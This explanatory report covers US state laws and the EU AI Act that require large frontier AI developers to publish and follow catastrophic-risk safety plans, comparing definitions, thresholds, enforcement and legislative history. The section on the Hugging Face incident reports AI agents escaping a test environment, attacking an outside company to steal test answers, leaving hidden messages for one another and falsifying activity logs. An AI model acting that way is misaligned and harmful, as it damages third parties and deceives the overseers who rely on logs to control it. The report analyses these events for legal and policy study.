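# Laws that require frontier AI developers to publish and follow catastrophic-risk safety plans

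## How voluntary AI safety plans became legal duties

Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws on the catastrophic risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The laws apply in full only to very large developers. They mainly require a developer to write a plan that explains how it assesses and reduces the risk that its models contribute to mass casualties or disaster-scale damage, publish the plan on its website, and follow it. If the developer fails to do any of these, the state's attorney general can sue, and a court can impose a civil penalty.

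The statutes call such a safety plan a "frontier AI framework". California's law, SB 53, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Legislators in New York and Illinois copied the wording almost unchanged. Only the California duty is in force so far. New York's starts in January 2027 and Illinois's in January 2028.

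Under the three states' frontier AI laws, each developer chooses its own danger thresholds and precautions, and the state holds it to those choices. None of the states sets a level of safety that a model must reach or lets an official stop a release because the model is too dangerous. Regulators of medicines and aircraft, by contrast, set the standard and check the product before anyone may sell it.

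### The legal terms

A *frontier model* is, loosely, one of the most powerful general-purpose AI models of its day, the kind that runs a chatbot or a coding assistant. The statutes define it more precisely as a *foundation model* whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, with general output and many possible uses. Only frontier-model developers whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million must have a plan.

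A *state attorney general*, an elected official in all three states, is the state's chief lawyer and represents the public in court, but is not a safety inspector. To obtain a penalty for a broken plan, the attorney general must file a civil case and prove the breach. The court then decides the amount, up to the statute's maximum. Nobody else can bring that case. The California legislature reserved it for the attorney general, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, rules out a *private right of action*, meaning that an injured person cannot sue for a breach of the statute itself but can still bring claims under other laws.

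A *civil penalty* is money that a court orders a wrongdoer to pay to the state. It involves no criminal conviction and, unlike damages, does not go to a victim. An *injunction* is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a company that disobeys one risks punishment for contempt of court. Suppose a developer's plan promises that outside experts will test every new model before release, but it releases one untested by them. A penalty would cost the developer money but leave the model on the market, while an injunction could require the developer to withdraw the model until the experts had tested it. The sections on violations in the California and New York laws provide for penalties but do not mention injunctions.

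### The companies' own plans

Safety plans began as a company practice. In September 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models by level of danger and set safeguards for each level. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

These documents share a conditional structure. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes it as a commitment, made in advance, to take certain safety measures once a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability. For instance, a developer might announce that if tests show a model could substantially help a novice build a biological weapon, it will not release the model until it has stronger filters on the model's answers and better protection against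 theft. This approach is attractive because the company decides what to do before it has a finished product and a launch date to defend.

The practice became an international pledge in May 2024, when sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. The British and South Korean governments had brokered the commitments. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below them. This last promise is stronger than anything the state laws now require, but it was not enforceable. A company that missed the deadline, or loosened its plan when a competitor pulled ahead, faced little more than criticism.

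In the findings of SB 53, California's legislators gave as a reason for the law that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. New York's legislature adopted nearly the same words. The laws took their form largely because legislators could make compulsory a document that the leading companies already produced, rather than invent a safety standard for a technology that few legislators understood. As a result, a company can satisfy much of the law with a modest plan.

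### California's two attempts

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was far more demanding. State senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced it in 2024, and the legislature passed it that summer. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the bill would have required developers to have safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a way to fully shut a model down before they began training it. It also called for yearly independent audits, reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, penalties proportional to the cost of the computing power used in training, and a duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm.

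Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that a law based on model size could miss smaller models put to dangerous uses, and asked for rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Newsom then convened academics and policy experts as the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025.

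The working group's approach is now called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that because companies hold most of the technical knowledge, the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies gain the means to check what they disclose. The study presents this as a way to address two risks, that legislating early may fix the wrong rules in place and that waiting may leave the public exposed. It assesses California's choice favourably but is not fully independent, since Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the working group, belongs to the study's writing group and has since joined Anthropic.

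Wiener's second bill, SB 53, put the working group's recommendations into statutory form. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the cuts that legislators made to meet the opposition. They removed the requirement for independent audits, which would have begun in 2030. They raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty by 90 percent. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust, by regulation, which developers the law covers. Instead of publishing their risk assessments of models in internal use, developers would send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

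The analysis calls the bill "a very light-touch approach" and much narrower than SB 1047. Anthropic supported the bill, as did labour and AI safety groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies, opposed it, and several larger business associations opposed it unless the legislature made further changes. Some of these positions may predate the last amendments, which were printed only days before the 11 September 2025 hearing.

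Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. Like SB 1047, it defines the models it covers by computing power, so it did not resolve his complaint about size. But SB 1047 would have imposed state requirements before training began, whereas SB 53 makes a developer answerable mainly for its own plan. A developer that makes a material change to its plan must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days.

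### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California acted. That version was stricter than California's law. It would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", giving the state its own standard to enforce alongside the developer's plan.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on the condition, according to the law firm Davis Polk, that the legislature pass changes the two sides had already agreed. This New York practice, called a chapter amendment, lets a governor sign a bill and renegotiate it at the same time. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment went to the legislature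 on 6 January 2026 and passed the second chamber on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The amending act repealed the whole article that the first act had created and replaced it with one modelled on SB 53. The new article omits the ban on unreasonably risky deployments. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the revenue test from SB 53 replaced a test based on computing, that maximum penalties fell by 90% and that enforcement moved to January 2027. New York kept some features of its own. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, will administer the law, keep a public list of large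 developers and write further rules.

Illinois became the third state to enact such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The Daily Herald reported that he said at the signing that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes as versions of one template, and all three do use the same thresholds and define catastrophic risk the same way.

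Illinois's major addition is the audit requirement. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify Illinois as the first state to make developers hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, also included an audit requirement, as did early drafts of SB 53 before California's legislators removed it. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency from 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a plan and undergo an audit begin on 1 January 2028. As in the other states, the penalty for breaking a plan depends on the attorney general, who has the exclusive right to sue under the bill as the Illinois Senate passed it.

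### The European route

The European Union reached a similar result by combining legislation with a voluntary code. Its AI Act, a regulation that binds companies directly in all member states, imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act states these duties briefly, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 supplies the detail. Under the Code, a provider must draw up a Safety and Security Framework before it places a model on the market. Signing is voluntary, but Article 55(2) of the Act, as Zhang and colleagues explain, allows a provider to rely on the Code to show that it meets its legal duties. A provider that does not sign has to show equivalent compliance by other means. Besides weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, the Code covers harmful manipulation of human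 behaviour, which the American statutes leave out.

### The position in December 2026

Only three states, California, New York and Illinois, appear to have enacted such a duty. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from late October, covers the same three. Connecticut may be next. In July, its Senate leaders, Looney, Duff and Maroney (2026), urged the 2027 legislature to follow those states.

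Congress has considered many AI proposals but has not passed a law of this kind. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by mid-September. Two of the drafts would *preempt* state AI laws, meaning that federal law would displace them. A bipartisan House draft from June would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The other is a Senate bill described in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would go well beyond state laws by combining a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models.

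| Law | Signed | Takes effect | Enforcing body | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Attorney general; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general; new office in the Department of Financial Services | Enacted, not yet in force |
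| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | Disclosure filing 1 January 2027; plan and audit 1 January 2028 | Attorney general; Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Enacted, main duties not yet in force |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | In force |

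## Which developers and which dangers the laws cover

Only a "large frontier developer" must write a safety plan, and the plan must cover only "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines both terms, and New York and Illinois adopted the definitions with few changes. The definition of catastrophic risk also helps determine which accidents a developer must report to the state. Which accidents must be reported became a practical question in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked another company.

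### Catastrophic risk

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material". It can arise when a developer builds, stores, uses or deploys a frontier model, if doing so would "materially contribute" to harm on a certain scale. The scale is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

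- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 does not define "foreseeable" or "material". In ordinary legal usage, "foreseeable" excludes dangers that nobody could reasonably have anticipated, and "material" excludes those too slight to affect a sensible decision. A model can "materially contribute" to a harm without being the only or main cause. If a terrorist group has the laboratory, the money and the intent, and a model supplies the missing expertise, the model has probably made a material contribution. The words "storage" and "use" extend the law to risks that arise before any release, such as the theft of a model's *weights*, the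 numerical parameters that training produces and that are needed to run the model.

The amendments of 5 September 2025 lowered the figure from 100 people to 50, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, had told Wiener at a hearing that 100 seemed like a lot. Wiener's communications director later said, "We had to pick a number." Lowering the figure was one of the few late changes that broadened the law.

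For the $1 billion threshold, property includes intangible property, so the destruction of valuable data may count, but a fall in the value of shares does not. If a cyberattack cost a bank $300 million in repairs and reduced its market value by $2 billion, only the $300 million would count.

The condition about human oversight leaves a large gap. A criminal gang that directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid is supervising it, so the cyberattack item does not cover the attack, however much damage it does. A developer could therefore leave human-directed hacking out of its plan and still satisfy the statute. The weapons item has no oversight condition, so it covers a model that coaches a terrorist.

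SB 53 also expressly excludes risks from information that the public can already find, in much the same form, "from a source other than a foundation model". This exclusion covers a model that repeats a chemistry textbook, but a developer cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same one. The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which would include most military use. The last exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. It adds little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the exclusions for public information, share values and federal activity among the changes that legislators made in response to the bill's opponents.

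### Large frontier developer

A company becomes a *frontier developer* when it trains or starts to train a frontier model and uses, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later *fine-tuning* (further training on narrower material) or *reinforcement learning* (training by reward for good results). The company must use that much computing power itself, so a business that adapts somebody else's model with a little extra training does not qualify. Davis Wright Tremaine similarly reads New York's law as excluding companies that only use, license or host other developers' models, or build applications on them.

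A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates (companies under common control with it) together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue from any line of business counts, so a small laboratory owned by a supermarket chain would meet the test. When Newsom signed the law, the San Francisco Public Press counted only five companies above both thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

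Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties under SB 53. They must publish a basic transparency report when they release a model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty section covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller company faces no civil penalty under the act for violating these duties.

New York's law applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research. Morrison Foerster notes that SB 53 contains neither limit. The EU's AI Act is broader. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Act has no revenue test, and the European Commission can also designate models below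 the computing threshold.

### Four hard cases

The three states require safety plans only from developers with enough revenue, and investment does not count as revenue. A laboratory that had raised $5 billion and trained one of the most capable models in the world, but sold nothing, would not have to write a plan in any of them. The EU would require one if the laboratory put the model on the European market. Because the states use revenue from the previous calendar year, a company whose sales are growing fast also has extra time before the requirement applies.

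California's legislators anticipated part of this problem and required the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definition of a large frontier developer so that it applies to "well-resourced" developers. The legislature would have to amend the law to make any such change. In their Carnegie Endowment study of November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still list the choice of companies to cover among the design decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

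On paper, SB 53 covers a foreign developer of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, if the company has enough revenue and a large enough model. The law does not require the developer to be in California, and the law firm Morrison Foerster thinks it may apply beyond the state's borders. Publishing the weights counts as "deploying" the model, which SB 53 defines as making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying. In New York, the attorney general would also have to show a connection with the state, such as operation of the model there.

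Enforcement would be harder because usually only the developer knows how much computing power a training run took, and a California court has little power over a company with no business or assets there. The law would not cover a foreign developer that reached similar capabilities with less than 10^26 operations. The legislature concedes in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

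Small harms can also add up to a large one. If fraudsters used one model in 40,000 separate scams and each victim lost $50,000, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold, and humans would be directing the scams anyway. The answer is less clear if one autonomous agent, left running for a month, steals the same sum from 40,000 bank accounts. SB 53 does not define "incident". The developer would argue that each theft was a separate incident. The attorney general would reply that one run of one model is a single incident, and could cite a clause that requires courts to construe the act "liberally" in favour of its purposes. The attorney general seems to have the better argument.

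Slow harm to individual users, such as a chatbot's effect on a child's mental health, is clearly outside the definition, and California has dealt with it in other statutes. One of these, SB 1119, which Newsom signed in September 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to assess the risks to children and submit to independent child safety audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*).

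The last case is a model still in training. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, but the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than that amount. Before the run passes that threshold, a developer could argue that it has no frontier model yet, so its plan does not apply to the unfinished one. This reading fits poorly with the definition of catastrophic risk, which includes risk from a model's development. The argument also stops mattering once the run passes 10^26 operations, even if training continues for months.

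Developers do not have to publish a transparency report until they deploy a model. Giving outside experts access mainly to evaluate the model does not count as deployment. A developer may therefore train, test and use a powerful model internally for a long time before the public learns anything about it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing open-source AI models. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported in September that OpenAI's *agents*, models that carry out long tasks without supervision, had exploited a software flaw to reach the internet. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had set them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that agents had left secret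 messages for one another on a message board and had faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack.

SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in that office, told an Assembly hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The statute lists four kinds of event:

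| Event | Harm required | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, on the natural reading | An autonomous cyberattack, but no reported harm on this scale |
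| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A frontier model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the event must show materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Most items on the list count only if harm has already happened, a requirement legislators chose late in the process. An earlier draft would have made developers report the theft or unauthorised modification of weights if it could lead to safety risks. The San Francisco Public Press reported that amendments on 5 September 2025 limited the duty to cases that result in injury or death. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, objected that stolen weights "should be a huge, huge red flag" because the injuries come after the theft. SB 53's whistleblower chapter uses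 a slightly wider definition, which also covers theft of weights if it damages property.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, so it is hard to say that the attack made this risk materialise if fewer than 51 people were hurt and the damage was under $1 billion. A more generous reading could still count the attack, because the agents carried it out without human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control. On that reading, the danger the law describes occurred on a small scale and caused some harm.

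The deception category is the only one that requires no injury or damage, and OpenAI's incident fits much of it. The category applies only if a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Falsifying activity logs is a clear example, because developers rely on logs to see what their agents have done.

The deception must also take place outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion lets developers test models for deception without having to report each one that deceives. The agents were in an evaluation, and OpenAI could argue that a hacking test invites a model to get round security controls. But OpenAI had designed the test to measure skill at hacking, and nothing suggests that it was meant to find out whether agents would forge their records.

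The remaining condition is the hardest to meet. The deception must occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and SB 53 doesn't say what the increase should be measured against. Hundreds of agents coordinated an attack on an outside company and hid part of what they did, which is evidence that a worse attack has become more likely. OpenAI could answer that the attack was aimed only at getting the answers to a test, and that it revealed a flaw in one test environment rather than a new ability to cause mass harm.

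The attorney general could reasonably argue that OpenAI had to report the incident, though that argument is far from certain. Snow's conclusion does not settle the matter. He spoke after OpenAI's staff had described the agents' message boards at a security conference, but before METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their findings in late August. A spokesperson for his office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident, which is true but does not address the narrower point about deception.

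Other rules would have given a clearer result. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 made an incident reportable if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and its list of incidents included a model escaping and a model acting autonomously without a user's request. The Hugging Face attack would very probably have qualified. An amendment in March 2026 replaced that test with California's, so New York will have the same gap when its law takes effect. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be. Wiener, who was running for Congress and had an obvious interest in saying so, told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would also have covered the attack.

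### Whether the plan covered the test

SB 53 may still have covered OpenAI's testing. The duty to plan depends on the activity and applies whether or not anything goes wrong, while the duty to report depends on the kind of event and usually on its consequences. A large developer's plan must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from "the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around oversight mechanisms. The statute does not define internal use, but running a model for weeks on the company's own systems to test it is use in any ordinary sense.

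An event can therefore show that a developer broke its plan even if the developer does not have to report it. Suppose a developer promises in its plan that no agent under test will have internet access unless staff are monitoring it. If the developer ignores that promise and an agent escapes, it has breached its plan even if the agent harms nobody. A developer may also follow every step of its plan and still have to report an incident, because it lost control of a model that injured someone.

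SB 53 only requires the plan to cover catastrophic risk, so a developer in OpenAI's position could argue that a break-in at one company, with damage far below $1 billion, was not a catastrophe. But the law defines catastrophic risk by what could foreseeably happen, and the actual damage is only evidence of that. Agents that can break out and attack one company might attack a hospital network next. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). His lawsuit of November 2026 relies on the state's law against unfair and unlawful business practices (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

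### OpenAI's proposed amendments

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. No other major AI company had yet called for changes to the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

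The proposed wording sets no threshold of deaths or dollars, and the word "could" means it covers near misses. It describes the attack on Hugging Face almost exactly, but it covers only harm to outsiders. If a model disabled its developer's own monitoring and never left the company's network, the new wording would not apply, and coverage would depend on the existing test for deception.

People often suspect that a large company asks for regulation to burden its rivals. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, a chief executive, who warned that competitors may be less able to absorb the costs. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The objection would be much weaker if legislators applied the duty only to large frontier developers, all of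 which have revenue above $500 million, and stronger if they applied it to every frontier developer, including those that are now exempt from having a plan.

The legislature does not appear to have acted on the request before its session ended on 31 August, ten days after OpenAI's post. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) highlights two other AI safety measures from the end of the session, AB 1405 and SB 813, which create a state-recognised system for auditing AI. OpenAI supported bills on independent safety assessments and standards for auditors, and two others, on companion chatbots and biological threats, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. In November, Ziosi and colleagues still wrote that California would need to ensure the government receives enough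 information about serious incidents.

The Department of Technology's yearly review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, although Newsom's office defended the law to Mission Local as "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Any change to the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident therefore has to start in the legislature. New York has a quicker route, because its Department of Financial Services may add reporting requirements through the rules it writes, according to Morrison Foerster.

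## What a safety plan must contain

SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The California Legislature requires every plan to address ten subjects, which fall into seven groups.

| Group | What the developer must describe |
|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | How it defines the levels of capability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it tests for them |
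| Mitigations | How it chooses precautions in light of the tests; how it uses outside experts to check the risk and the precautions |
| Release decisions | How it reviews the tests and precautions before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company |
| Security | How it protects unreleased weights against theft and tampering, by its own staff as well as outsiders |
| Incident response | How it identifies critical safety incidents and responds to them |
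| Governance | How it makes sure that staff carry out the plan; when it updates the plan; how it takes account of official standards and industry best practice |
| Internal use | How it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight |

The security requirement covers only the weights, so a plan need not deal with the theft of training methods, although a rival who stole those might be able to build a similar model. If the public can use a model only through a website, its weights presumably still count as unreleased, because the developer has not given them to anyone.

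The plan must describe a review before internal use only if the company will use the model "extensively", a word that SB 53 does not define. Thousands of copies writing the company's software would count as extensive use, but a few researchers trying out a new model for a week probably would not. A separate requirement covers catastrophic risk from any internal use, so the plan must also explain how the company manages any such risk from a small internal trial.

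The developer has a lot of choice on other subjects. It must describe its approach to using outside experts, but it could write that it consults them when its own staff lack the necessary knowledge, and then decide that its staff always have it. It must explain how it incorporates standards, but it need not adopt any particular one. It must have governance practices, but it need not put a named executive in charge of them.

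### Describing an approach and meeting a standard

SB 53 requires a plan that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" the ten subjects. The list sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, no minimum set of tests and no precaution that every developer must take. A company that explains how it sets its thresholds has covered that subject, whether the thresholds are strict or lax.

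The act still implies a minimum. The definition calls for protocols, which are ordinarily procedures that someone can carry out, so a page of general principles would not be enough. A developer would also struggle to describe how it applies mitigations if it had none. Beyond that, the act comes closest to setting a standard of conduct in its findings, where legislators wrote that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". Findings can help a court interpret a statute, but they do not impose a duty.

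Wiener's earlier bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have required a developer to "take reasonable care to avoid producing a covered model" that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties or, for some kinds of event, at least $500 million in damage. Courts already apply the standard of reasonable care to drivers and surgeons. It means the care that a sensible person would take in the same position, as decided by the court rather than the defendant.

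SB 1047 would have required a developer to write a safety plan whose measures, if they worked, would satisfy its duty of care. The plan would have been evidence in a lawsuit, where the court could have considered its quality, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and whether it was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to the plans of companies with similarly powerful models. A developer that faithfully followed a poor plan could therefore have lost, even though the same conduct satisfies SB 53's duty to follow the plan.

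SB 1047 would also have required developers to state the plan's requirements "in an objective manner and with sufficient detail and specificity" for an outsider to check whether the company had met them. Developers would have had to describe the conditions under which they would shut a model down completely. Every year, a senior officer would have had to send the attorney general an assessment of the risk that the plan would not be enough even if followed. SB 53 has no equivalent requirements.

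An April 2024 draft of the California bill was stricter still. It would have made developers name "specific tests and test results that would be sufficient" to rule out a hazardous capability with a reasonable margin for safety. By August the bill required only a testing procedure that took reasonable care to find out whether a model had such a capability. The change is understandable, since nobody could then say with confidence which test results would rule one out, but it shows that legislators were already moving away from fixed technical requirements before Newsom vetoed the bill.

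Both SB 1047 and New York's original RAISE Act included a ban on some releases. In the version that the New York State Senate passed in June 2025, a large developer could not release a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists this ban under the heading "Strict Liability", which means legal responsibility that does not depend on carelessness. The label is partly right, because a developer that had tested conscientiously and missed the danger would still have broken the ban. But the attorney general would have had to show that the risk was unreasonable, and a court would probably have considered what the developer could have done to reduce it.

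The original New York ban counted harm done by a human criminal against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the criminal's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The amended act drops these conditions, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows, and covers any risk to which a model would "materially contribute". Developers now have to plan for more kinds of misuse, but the act no longer forbids them to release a model because of one.

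The argument for dropping these standards is that they were hard to apply in advance. No court has decided what reasonable care in training a frontier model requires, and there is no long record of accidents to infer it from. A developer could spend heavily on safety and learn only at trial that it should have done something else. A developer that writes its own plan knows what it has to do, but the public has no assurance that following the plan will make the model safe.

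### What New York, Illinois and the EU add

New York kept California's ten subjects but requires a plan that "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" each of them, according to the text on the New York State Senate website. "Handles" suggests an existing practice, while California's verb, "approaches", could cover an attitude or an intention. The attorney general could also cite the words "in detail" directly against a vague plan. Because the act penalizes failure to publish a "compliant document", a plan with too little detail could be a violation even if the developer follows it completely.

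The required level of detail may depend on the new office in the Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the department may write rules to implement the act "as needed", a broad power that no California agency has under SB 53. The department could plausibly require a plan to state its actual thresholds. It would have more difficulty defending a rule that set those thresholds, because the act asks only for a description.

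An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, on the State Senate website, contained almost the same requirement as SB 1047, that a third party should be able to tell readily whether a developer had followed its plan. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed in June 2025, and the 2026 amendment did not restore it.

Illinois uses California's weaker verb but adds a yearly audit, which will test the plan's contents as well as the company's conduct. The act, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the whole section on plans, including the ten subjects. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has appointed senior staff with enough power to carry out the plan. The law does not forbid a company from leaving nobody in charge, but this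 assessment makes doing so awkward. The auditor does not have to say whether the thresholds are low enough to keep people safe.

The EU requires the most. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must set out *acceptance criteria*, including a series of risk tiers, for deciding whether a risk is low enough to accept. They must justify these criteria and at least outline the safeguards they would need once a model reaches each tier. In California, a developer can describe its thresholds and mitigations without showing which threshold leads to which mitigation.

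The Code also has several requirements that the state laws lack. A signatory must estimate when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier reached so far, as a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and give its assumptions. It must explain whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence its decision to go ahead with a model. It must name the points during a model's life, such as a certain amount of training computation, at which it will run extra tests. The Code and all three states require a developer to review its plan at least once a year, but only the Code specifies what the review must examine. The signatory must assess whether the plan is adequate for its current models and those it expects over the next twelve months, and identify any times it did not follow the plan.

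The Code falls between SB 53 and SB 1047 in the level of safety it requires. Companies' plans are meant to "ensure the systemic risks stemming from their models are acceptable", which is a standard for the result, but each company defines "acceptable" for itself. If a model fails the company's criteria, the company must add safeguards and reassess the risk. The plan must also be at least "state-of-the-art", which gives the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, grounds to object when a company falls well behind its competitors. Following the Code does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the AI Act.

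### Two plans for the same risk

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each have to plan for the risk that a model will carry out a large cyberattack on its own. Alder writes:

> We evaluate our models for dangerous cyber capabilities using methods suited to each model. Where we find a significant risk, we apply proportionate safeguards. Senior leaders may consider delaying a release if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

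Birch writes:

> Before every release, we have the model attack 40 simulated company networks without human help. If it takes control of four or more, we will not release it until an outside firm has confirmed that our safeguards block at least 99% of attempts to make it attack a network.

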